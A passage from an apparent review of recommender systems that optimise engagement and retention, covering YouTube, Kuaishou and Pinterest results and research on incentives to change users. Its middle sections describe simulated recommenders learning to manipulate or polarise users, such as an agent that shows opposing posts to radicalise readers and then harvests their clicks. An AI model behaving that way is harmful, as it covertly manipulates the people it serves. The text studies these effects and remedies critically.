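These gains can't be added together because YouTube tested each change against a different version of its system. The correction for the logging policy achieved its technical purpose, nearly tripling the share of candidates from outside the items the old system favoured.

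The tests' implications for users are less clear. Chen and colleagues took the 0.53% rise in videos viewed as a sign that people were "getting more enjoyment". When the next change led people to watch slightly fewer videos but for longer, the researchers called that a better experience too. Both interpretations could be correct, but the published results include no measure of enjoyment to test them against.

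The tests also don't show the benefit of a longer horizon, because both versions in each test used the same reward. *RecoMind* (2025) comes closer to showing it by comparing a policy that maximises reward over a whole session with one that considers only the next step, on 40 million users of a video-streaming platform. The session-level policy increased the number of watches by 8.85%. Looking further ahead can therefore raise engagement, though *RecoMind* also counts this as a gain in satisfaction.

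SlateQ, which *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) introduced, deals with the page of recommendations differently. It estimates the long-term value of showing a whole page, or slate. There are far too many slates to evaluate separately: choosing and ordering ten videos out of 1,000 allows about 10³⁰ of them. SlateQ assumes that the user picks at most one item and calculates

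value of slate = Σ P(user picks item i) × long-term value of item i once picked

Suppose half of the users shown a page would pick a music clip and go on to watch 10 minutes in total, while a fifth would pick a documentary and watch 60. The page's expected viewing time is 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 17 minutes, of which the documentary contributes 12. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes the reward as immediate engagement with the chosen item, such as a watched video, and says that engineers set the discount factor to match the expected length of a session. SlateQ therefore optimised engagement only up to the end of a visit.

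### Kuaishou's reward for coming back

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, used reinforcement learning to optimise user behaviour beyond a single visit. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) presents Reinforcement Learning for User Retention (RLUR), an algorithm designed to minimise the time between a user's last request in one session and their first request in the next.

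Each time the app requests more videos, other models predict eight user responses to each candidate, including watch time, likes, follows and comments. RLUR then assigns each prediction a weight from 0 to 4, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums. Facebook's staff chose such weights by hand, but Kuaishou's algorithm resets them for every request to try to bring that user back sooner.

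If Tᵢ is the gap after session i, RLUR minimises

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

with γ = 0.95. The gap after the fifteenth session counts about half as much as the first. Discounting applies only between sessions, because otherwise the reward would fade before it reached the early requests of a long one. With 50 requests in a session and a discount of 0.95 at each, the first request would get only 8% of the credit.

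Return time is difficult to learn from because it usually arrives hours later and provides only one number for a whole session of videos. RLUR therefore also rewards watch time in seconds, plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares. A bonus for unfamiliar user histories encourages it to explore. One model estimates future return times, another estimates these immediate rewards, and the policy's training objective weights the two estimates equally. Because Kuaishou's system still rewarded engagement, it is not a pure test of rewarding retention.

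Return time is also noisy, because people open an app more or less often for reasons unrelated to its recommendations. To account for this, RLUR divides the actual gap between visits by a predicted gap, so a lower score is better. For someone with a predicted gap of 10 hours, returning after 5 hours scores 0.5 and returning after 20 hours scores 2. RLUR caps the score at 3 so that one long absence doesn't dominate the training.

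Very active users return quickly whatever they see, so their data could dominate training. Kuaishou therefore trained separate policies for more active and less active users. Training can also become unstable because the policy keeps changing before feedback on its earlier choices arrives. Kuaishou added a term meant to give less weight to examples on which the current policy differs most from the one that produced them.

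In a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs, users returned after 2.00 days on average under a basic version of the algorithm that considered only the next return. Counting later returns as well, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, reduced this to 1.96 days. The full algorithm added techniques for handling delay and noise, which reduced it further to 1.89 days, a larger improvement than the longer horizon gave.

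Kuaishou then compared RLUR on live users with a common method of searching for good ranking weights. For the first 80 days the gains grew slowly. They rose sharply between days 80 and 100, which Cai and colleagues don't explain, and then levelled off:

| Metric | Gain from RLUR |
|---|---|
| How often users opened the app | +0.450% |
| Daily active users | +0.2% |
| Retention after one day | +0.053% |
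| Retention after seven days | +0.063% |

These percentages are small but valuable at Kuaishou's size, because a gain of 0.2% means 200,000 more daily users for every 100 million. Kuaishou launched RLUR across its app and reports that the gains have persisted.

### Better service or stronger habit?

Cai and colleagues say that retention "reflects user satisfaction", and often it probably does. But if two people start opening Kuaishou more often, RLUR receives the same reward from both, even if one does so because it now suggests recipes worth cooking and the other has begun to check it at every idle moment and wishes they could stop.

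None of the YouTube, SlateQ and RLUR papers measured whether users' preferences had changed. Google's study measured a lasting change in users, but in their willingness to click ads rather than in what they wanted from search.

Kuaishou could have used Google's post-period method here, giving both groups the same recommender after 100 days. If the gap in app openings had closed at once, that would probably have meant that RLUR made better recommendations. If the gap had persisted, RLUR would have changed the users, or at least their expectations of the app. The company would still have had to ask users whether they welcomed the change, because people who had learnt to trust the feed and people who couldn't stop using it would both keep returning.

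*Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes work at Spotify based on the hypothesis that recommendations improve long-term satisfaction by fostering "item-level listening habits", such as returning to the same podcast. One model predicts whether a user will try an item, another predicts how strong the habit will become, and the system combines the two predictions into a score. A listening habit is a plausible sign that a user values a podcast, but the score would also favour a podcast that people keep playing without much enjoying it.

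The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines long-term value by users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences", which a platform might learn by asking people directly or through surveys. A higher rate of users returning to the platform could count as evidence of such value, but would not define it.

### What platforms have published since 2024

Large platforms have continued to optimise for return visits. Kuaishou's *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) extends the idea to the relationship between a viewer and a particular creator. The company used the method to maximise revenue on a live-streaming feed, where viewers can pay for gifts to performers, and revenue rose by 38.64%. On the short-video feed, the same approach increased watch time by only 0.131% and weekly retention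 by only 0.021%. "Long-term value" can therefore mean very different things depending on the reward.

*HGenPush* (2026) reports that a new system for choosing Kuaishou's push notifications raised daily active users by 0.181%, close to RLUR's gain of 0.2%. Daily use is a doubtful measure of how well an app serves people, because a notification can bring them back to an app that has not improved, though some of these notifications may have told people about videos they were glad to see.

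Pinterest, where people save images and ideas, has tried optimising for whether people use what they save. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test, with about 12 million users in each group, of a recommender trained to predict whether people would return to an item. Clicks on revisited items rose by around 1%, and the number of active users by about 0.1%. Returning to a saved recipe seems better evidence of usefulness than lingering on a video, but Pinterest still judged the change by engagement and activity.

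*Evaluating for the long term* recounts one of the more encouraging results, an older experiment in which YouTube made its home page recommendations more varied. More users then watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew over more than four months. This fits the industry's argument well, since people might appreciate variety only gradually, but the effect could also have grown because users were forming a habit.

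Retention takes a long time to measure, so companies often optimise a faster substitute. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that Pinterest tracks "Successful Sessions", which correlate with weekly use. In *GenRec* (2026), Netflix calls true long-term metrics "noisy and delayed". It uses past data to estimate how strongly each kind of short-term engagement is associated with long-term outcomes, and gives the more promising kinds more weight in training. One aim is to stop its recommender from favouring binge-watching over discovery. The reward is a proxy for retention, which is a proxy for satisfaction, so Goodhart's law could apply at both steps.

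## Why an engagement optimiser can gain by changing its users, 2017 to 2023

Before YouTube described its reinforcement-learning recommender, outside researchers were warning that engagement systems might learn to change people. In *Unknowable Manipulators*, Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017) treated a social media feed as a reinforcement-learning problem whose state includes an estimate of the user's state of mind. They argued that a program with detailed user data, quick feedback on users' reactions and a powerful learning method could find harmful strategies that its operators neither intended nor understood.

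The paper compares the feed to a bar owner who wants to sell more drinks. The owner can ask customers to buy another, put up pictures of people enjoying themselves, or hand out free salty snacks that make everyone thirsty. The paper's concern is influence like the salty snacks, which is indirect and which most customers don't notice. A feed that earns money from energy drinks could advertise them to a student who is already tired, or it could make the student tired by showing them things that keep them up at night. The paper contains no experiment on feeds. Its closest evidence is a program that learned to win an Atari boxing game by trapping its opponent in a corner.

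The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued more specifically in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a recommender can do well by making its users' preferences more predictable. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) quotes his explanation that reinforcement learning "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable".

Predictable users help a recommender because even a perfect model of an unpredictable person is often wrong. Suppose a site has articles on ten topics, and a reader is equally likely to pick any of them. No recommender can correctly guess the reader's choice more than 10% of the time. If the reader comes to pick politics nine times out of ten, a recommender that always guesses politics is right 90% of the time. A system that maximises clicks gains only if the user becomes predictable in what they click, since someone who ignores everything is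 also predictable.

### Incentives that training hides

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a system causes in its own future inputs, and tested when the incentive to cause one arises. A news recommender can cause such a shift by changing who visits, for example by showing inflammatory articles that put off moderate readers, or by changing what a given reader clicks. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a false story if they have seen it before, so showing one could increase later interest in similar stories.

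Such a shift can be good. For example, a collision alarm is meant to make drivers brake, which changes the data it later receives. The news recommender's score is a problem because it rises whether the recommender gets better at predicting readers or makes them easier to predict.

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

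A recommender has an incentive to drive away readers who are hard to predict whenever some readers are easier to predict than others. But the incentive stays hidden if engineers train the recommender only to predict the next click, because training then doesn't reward it for the mix of readers who turn up tomorrow. Even if the incentive is revealed, the recommender may not pursue it, perhaps because it is too difficult to learn which articles drive which readers away.

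A system can therefore look safe because of a detail of its training. If engineers change that detail but keep the same metric, they may reveal an incentive that already existed.

### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues designed two "unit tests" to find out when this happens. In each, a learner can improve its score either as intended or by changing its own future inputs, and it passes if it does not use the second method.

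The first is a prediction problem. At each step the learner guesses two random numbers, y₁ and y₂:

y₁ ~ N(0, sσ²)  and  y₂ ~ N(0, 1)

N(0, v) is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance v, and s is a hidden state that is either 0 or 1. The learner's loss is its squared error, so the best guess for both y₁ and y₂ is 0. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for y₂, s will be 0 at the next step, so y₁ will have no variance and the learner can predict it perfectly.

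Guessing just over 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but it makes the other number easier to predict at the next step, which cuts the error there by σ². If σ² is 1, a learner that always guesses 0 has a total expected error of 2 per step, while one that keeps guessing just over 0.5 for y₂ soon has a total of 1.25.

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

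| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent 0.5 more now, whatever it did last time, while cooperating adds 1 to its next reward. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile for any discount factor γ above 0.5. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent with γ = 0. A truly myopic agent should defect, so defecting counts as a pass. Cooperating means giving up reward now to get a more rewarding situation later, as a recommender would if it changed its user.

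Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, it scores them all and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The metric stayed the same, and the inner training still looked only at the immediate reward, but large populations often failed.

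One reason is that the outer loop optimises over a longer time horizon than the learners do. It scores each learner on its last step before selection, and that score depends partly on the situation the learner created earlier. A learner that happens to cooperate more than the others ends up in a better situation, so the outer loop copies it. Larger populations are more likely to contain such a learner, and more frequent selection gives it more chances to spread.

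Population-based training could fail even when it selected learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too. Steady cooperators score 0 and steady defectors score −0.5, so selecting on one step's score still favours cooperators.

They tested the two explanations separately. A different outer loop, which adjusted the agents to maximise their total reward between selections, produced cooperation only when it covered more than one step. To isolate the correlation between past and present moves, they used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, with γ = 0 and no outer loop. When they gave it a particular starting state and one artificial memory of defecting, it learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without those, it always learned to defect. So setting γ to zero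 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, although without an outer loop the agents cooperated only in this contrived setup.

### A simulated news site and the A/B test

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, a small neural network chooses an article type for the top spot, and the reader clicks something. Readers who like the top article's topic become more likely to return, and every reader becomes a little more interested in that topic. The network learns to predict clicks.

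The researchers ran 20 such networks at a time, each with its own copy of the readership, with and without population-based training. In the runs with this training, the networks with the most accurate predictions replaced the least accurate ones every ten steps. A network's predictions could be more accurate because it modelled its readers better or because they had become easier to predict.

Population-based training made the networks accurate sooner. It also made the readership and its interests change faster, and increased the overall change in interests. After a few hundred steps, the site usually had only one type of reader left.

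Better predictions could explain part of this, because an accurate recommender shows people their favourite topic more often, which in this simulation strengthens their interest in it. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared networks at the same level of accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, readers still changed more with population-based training, but below 60% they changed less. The general pattern also depended on the simulation's settings, and held when the site began with a fairly even mix of readers and loyalty changed faster than interests.

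A/B testing and retraining resemble this outer loop. If one version makes its users easier to engage during the test, the added engagement counts in its favour, even if every version only predicts the next click. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* argues that such retraining and tuning might push systems that optimise short-term metrics towards long-term manipulation.

This is an argument by analogy, and neither paper measured such pressure on a real platform, where it may be weak. In the simulation, a network kept the same readers for a whole run and faced selection every ten steps, whereas YouTube tested each change to its reinforcement-learning recommender for only several days. Most users may not change much in that time, and any change would be hard to detect in such noisy data. But Google adjusted its ad auction after its study of ad blindness, which shows that an outer loop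 can respond to learned changes in users. Google made that adjustment deliberately, and users probably benefited, but the same procedure could also favour changes that users would not welcome.

### Drawing the incentive

An engineer would like to know whether an incentive is present before training anything. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a method based on causal influence diagrams. These are drawings of a decision problem with one kind of node for the system's decision, another for the quantity it maximises, and a third for everything else that matters. Arrows show what affects what. For a recommender, the important part looks like this:

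posts shown → user's opinions → clicks

posts shown → clicks

The system chooses posts to maximise clicks. The direct arrow from posts to clicks is the intended path, since people click posts that suit them. The designers would rather the system did not use the path through the user's opinions.

Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* to describe this. Informally, they ask whether it would make any difference to the system's reward if it could choose its influence on the user's opinions separately from everything else it does. Formally, there is such an incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision d,

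E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

where U is the total reward, and both expectations take account of what the system has observed.

Suppose a user clicks on 50% of apolitical posts and 30% of political ones, but a feed of political posts stirs the user up and raises their click rate on political posts to 55%. The best policy for maximising clicks is then to show political posts. We can test whether this policy benefits from changing the user's opinions by imagining that the user sees the same political posts but holds the opinions they would have had after an apolitical feed. The click rate would then be 30% instead of 55%, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions, meaning that the system can get more clicks by influencing them.

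Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a diagram with a single decision, this incentive is possible exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward, so the diagram alone is enough to check for the possibility. The user's original opinions don't meet this condition, however useful it might be to control them, because the posts come too late to affect them.

The drawing has no numbers, so it can't show how strong an incentive is. In the earlier example of the broad and narrow users, the dangerous path exists at every discount factor above zero, but changing the user is worthwhile only above 0.625. The engineer must also know which arrows belong in the drawing, which is often disputed when the drawing includes people's opinions.

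### User tampering in a political feed

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) applied these diagrams to the kind of recommender that companies and researchers were building. Such a system usually records what users clicked, and its designers don't try to represent users' opinions. In the paper's example, two students, Alice and Bob, have both clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click an article about federal politics next. The diagram therefore needs a node for the hidden opinions, with an arrow into it from earlier recommendations and another from it to later clicks, which creates the path that allows the incentive.

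They define user tampering in two stages. It is *learnable* if the system could increase its expected reward by affecting the user's hidden opinions. A system *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, its policy makes a different recommendation from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations never affected opinions. The second definition is useful because it compares two policies and doesn't depend on any view about the system's intentions.

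To test whether a standard algorithm would exploit it, they simulated a feed that recommends 30 posts to each of five users, with each post coming from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The algorithm earns one point per click, and its discount factor, γ, is 0.999. The moderate left-wing user, for instance, starts with a 30% chance of clicking a left-wing post, 25% for a centrist post and 10% for a right-wing post.

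The users can also become more polarised. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a limit of 75%. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarised, but they call their version greatly simplified.

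In an invented example, seeing a right-wing post multiplies the moderate left-wing user's chance of clicking each later left-wing post by 1.1, from 30% to 33%. Showing that post instead of a left-wing one lowers the chance of an immediate click from 30% to 10%, an expected loss of 0.2 clicks. Each later left-wing post recovers 0.03 clicks, so it takes seven to make up the loss. Antagonising the user therefore increases total clicks if done early on, but not when fewer than seven left-wing posts remain.

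The researchers trained a Q-learning agent that observed only how many posts it had recommended from each source and how many of them the user had clicked. With left-wing users, the agent learned a strategy in three phases. During roughly the first quarter of the session it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, despite their low click rate. In the second half it showed left-wing posts, which the users were now more inclined to click. With right-wing users, it followed the same strategy with left and right swapped. It mostly showed centrist posts to the centrist user, whom it had no way to polarise in the simulation.

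The agent did the same with four users it had not encountered in training, and retraining it several times produced much the same policy. It learned this policy only from the record of which sequences of posts led to more clicks, without data labelled as opinions or any instruction to polarise anyone.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had the highest click rate so far. It earned about as much reward as the agent did. They find this worrying because the agent kept settling on tampering when a much less manipulative policy would have done about as well. But it also means that tampering gained the system very little, even in a simulation designed to make it possible. A platform in that position could forbid tampering and lose very little reward, if it knew that tampering was happening.

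### Removing the incentive

If a path in the diagram causes the problem, one remedy is to remove it. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones, with the predictions made by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user then doesn't increase the reward, because the model still reflects those original preferences. The system should still recommend posts that suit them.

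Whether the proposal works depends on how engineers build the click model. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that they commonly train it on past user data, which already contain people's reactions to earlier recommendations. The model might learn that users who see a stream of political posts go on to click more of them, and the reward would then again favour influencing users. The paper's test for this is whether the system's policy would change if people reacted differently to being influenced. The policy would change if the click model were trained on such data.

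Everitt and colleagues had anticipated the danger and suggested training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered that post alone. The same diagram fits both designs, so engineers can't tell from it which one they have. Kasirzadeh and Evans add that a frozen model goes out of date. Someone who becomes interested in politics for their own reasons would keep getting a feed designed for their earlier interests.

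Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive with a method they call context swapping. After every step, each learner moves to a different copy of the environment, with a different group of users. If it gives up some reward to make its users more rewarding, another learner gets the benefit. A platform could do something similar by reassigning users to different versions of its system every day, much as Google drew a fresh comparison group each day in its study of ads.

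Context swapping reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma test to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of only ten learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also worked in the prediction test, but it failed in the news simulation, where readers changed about as much as before. Krueger and colleagues think it failed because the separate readerships grow apart, so when a learner is moved to a new one, the people there need different recommendations.

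Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the news simulation and got a slightly worse result for context swapping. Swapping slowed the change in readers' interests at first, because the networks learned more slowly. But the variety of readers eventually made the networks more accurate, and interests ended up changing more than they did without swapping.

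Their own remedy begins by marking part of the world as *delicate*. By this they mean that it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs are one of their examples. They then train the system on a path-specific objective, which counts only the reward that an action earns without going through the delicate part:

value of a = E[U if the system does a, but Z develops as it would under ā]

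Z is the delicate state and ā is a default action, such as a random recommendation. The system still adapts when the delicate state changes, but it gets no reward for changing that state.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Under the path-specific objective, training calculates rewards as if the person were still there, so pushing them earns nothing extra and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

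The same calculation reverses the result for the broad and narrow users. With γ = 0.9, always showing sensational items was worth 6.57 to the system, compared with 5 for quality items, because some users turned narrow and clicked more. If the user's type is the delicate state and the default feed leaves a broad user broad, the sensational feed is worth 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4, which is less than the quality feed's 5.

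But if the broad user clicks sensational items 60% of the time to begin with, the path-specific value of the sensational feed is 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. The system therefore shows it anyway, as a myopic policy would, and the user may still turn narrow as a side effect. Removing the incentive to change people protects them only if they are unlikely to be harmed by accident, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political views might be fairly stable, since people already live with pressure from many directions. But they add that this could fail if the content that most interests someone now also happens to radicalise them.

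Their version of the news simulation was unstable in this sense. They tried three ways of estimating how readers' interests would have developed by default, over 100 runs. All three slowed the drift in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and each added less than 15% to the training time. As intended, they did not interfere with readers' growing loyalty to the site, which a site may fairly win through good service. Some drift in interests remained. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some, because readers always became more interested in whatever they saw.

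Using this method on a real feed would be much harder than in a simulation, where the designers can rerun the world with a different feed. They would need a causal model of how each person's preferences would have developed under the default, but they can't observe those preferences directly. Beyond a single step, no experiment can establish the path-specific effect without further assumptions. The designers must also decide which parts of a person are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

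Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a simpler approach, in which a feed could combine several models. The model representing the user would optimise only for short-term outcomes, while models representing other interests, such as those of content creators, would optimise for long-term ones. They did not test this, and it would not remove the side effects or any outer loop.

### When influence counts as manipulation

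*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* examines four criteria for calling a system's influence manipulative: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. No single criterion is decisive. An incentive may never affect what a system does, and a system without one could still influence someone in a manipulative way by chance.

Intent would distinguish accidental effects on users from reliable patterns. The paper treats a system as having intent if we can understand its behaviour as the result of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves an objective. A system can have intent in this sense without being conscious, and its intent does not excuse its designers. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but one proposal is to check whether the system would adapt if its actions affected people differently. The simulated political feed seems to meet that standard, since it antagonised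 the users it could polarise and left the centrist alone.

Influence is covert when people don't know how a system is trying to change them. On this account, people who know about the influence have been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. Almost no one understands in detail how their feed works, so nearly all recommendation might be covert to some degree. Asking people whether a system has influenced them doesn't settle whether the influence was covert, because they may be wrong or the question may prompt them to say yes.

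Judging whether a recommender has harmed someone by changing them requires comparing them with how they would otherwise have been. The person's starting point is a poor baseline, because people change anyway and often for the better, as when they learn something from the news. The alternative baseline is how the person would have changed without the recommender, but that could mean with a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's app or no app at all. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include a program that chooses maths exercises to change what a student knows.

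A more basic objection is that the simulations assume the effect they display. Krueger and colleagues write that the shift in readers happens "by construction". In the news site, seeing a topic always increases interest in it, and in the political feed, opposing posts always push left- and right-wing users further towards their own side. Sparr's (2022) master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, builds on an earlier version of Kasirzadeh and Evans's paper and studies agents that a designer deliberately rewards for shifting political beliefs. Sparr says the thesis is not meant to prove that such tampering is happening now, or even that it is possible with current methods.

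The main claim about learning algorithms is conditional, so the objection doesn't refute it. If recommendations change what people click, and a system's training or selection rewards the later clicks, an ordinary algorithm can find and exploit that connection without being explicitly programmed to. This was not obvious beforehand, especially for learners with a discount factor of zero. But we can't infer the size, or even the direction, of the effect in real people from the simulations. If opposing posts made users slightly less partisan, so that they clicked fewer posts from their own side, the same Q-learning agent could get more reward by no longer showing opposing posts.

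## How engagement departs from what users say they want, 2020 to 2025

A feed can serve people badly without changing them if its metric doesn't match what they want now, for example because it leaves out some of the things they care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out how much damage such an omission can do.

### What happens to whatever the metric leaves out

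In their model, the state of the world, s, has L attributes, and people's utility, U(s), rises with each one. A cost, C(s), also rises with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, so once the cost reaches 0, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum. The designers give the system a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The system then gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

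If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the system would not have finished optimising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. None can go below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Diversity is hard to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The values below are invented.

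| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later still | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy raises utility at first, because the feed starts with too little revenue and engagement quality. After the second row, the proxy keeps rising but utility falls and ends lower than it started.

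The loss here is small, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that it can be arbitrarily large if, for every utility level u, the states that are both possible and at least as good as u form a compact set. In this setting, that means no attribute can rise or fall without limit within the set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, fully optimising any incomplete proxy will bring utility down to any given level.

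Diminishing returns usually produce this situation, because each extra unit of revenue is worth less than the last or requires giving up more of something else. But harm is not guaranteed if the trade-off never gets worse. Suppose giving up one unit of diversity always yields one unit of revenue, and people value the two equally however much they have of each. The system can then keep removing diversity without lowering utility. Harm is also not guaranteed if the omitted attributes can't fall far, perhaps because a law or a team of moderators keeps them at a tolerable level.

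Designers could instead try to hold constant the attributes that the proxy omits. Any gain in a well-chosen proxy would then be a real gain, but designers would have to protect attributes they had never listed.

Designers could also revise the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't work, because the system could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone responded. But if the system never sacrifices more of an omitted attribute than it needs to, the designers can build the proxy from the attributes that currently matter most at the margin, run the system briefly and reconsider. In the example, they would optimise revenue and engagement quality until all four attributes reached 5, and then stop.

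To know when to stop, they would have to track diversity and well-being, which they had left out because both were hard to measure. The theorem also concerns a fixed proxy that a system optimises as far as possible, whereas YouTube and Facebook have repeatedly revised their metrics. The theorem is therefore a good argument for continuing to revise a metric, but weak evidence about how bad any actual feed has become.

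### An impulsive self and a reflective self

People watch and click more than they would like, but a model that equates engagement with benefit treats any increase in the metric as good. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare these users to a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

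Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two selves. An impulsive self, "system 1", reacts to each item in a feed as it comes. A reflective self, "system 2", looks ahead, and they treat its preferences as what the user really wants. An item is worth v on average to the reflective self, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. The item tempts the impulsive self with probability p, in which case the user automatically goes on to the next one. They call p the "moreishness" of the content.

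A visit has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net worth of v − W. In the second phase the user gets nothing more from the feed but can't leave until an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Adding the two phases gives

expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

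expected welfare per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and doesn't if expected welfare is negative. With W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, more tempting content has these effects:

| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

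If a company makes its content steadily more tempting, a user's visits get longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this explains why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the platform's heaviest users.

The company could also have reached an average session of 14 items by leaving p at 0 and raising q to about 0.93, so that the feed stayed interesting for longer. Welfare would then be 7 instead of 1. In the model, the company wants only to make its users happy, so the mistake doesn't depend on greed.

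Temptation isn't always bad, since the items that are hardest to resist may also be better. If v = 1.5 + p, welfare rises from 5 at p = 0 to about 9.7 at p = 0.68, then falls to zero at about p = 0.93, where visits are longest.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available content, it must be more moreish, or hold the reflective self's interest for longer while each item is worth less, or both. A long series of instructional videos does the second if one short video would have been enough, even without any weakness of will on the user's part. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best feed they could have.

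### How much use people would rather avoid

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured this kind of conflict in real users. The study recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The app let a random group set daily time limits that took effect the next day, and most of the group could not override their limits immediately. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept using them until the final weeks. The group's use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average for three weeks of access to the limits, which suggests that they did not fully trust themselves to stop at the right time.

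Some participants were chosen in a separate random draw to receive $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. This group used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day, a fall of 39%. They still used them for 19 fewer minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 fewer in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had reduced their desire to use them, which is evidence of habit.

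Allcott and colleagues then estimated how much app use is caused by self-control problems. Assuming the limits removed those problems entirely, the direct effect is 22 minutes a day. But giving in today also strengthens the habit, which increases later use. Including this brings the estimate to 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

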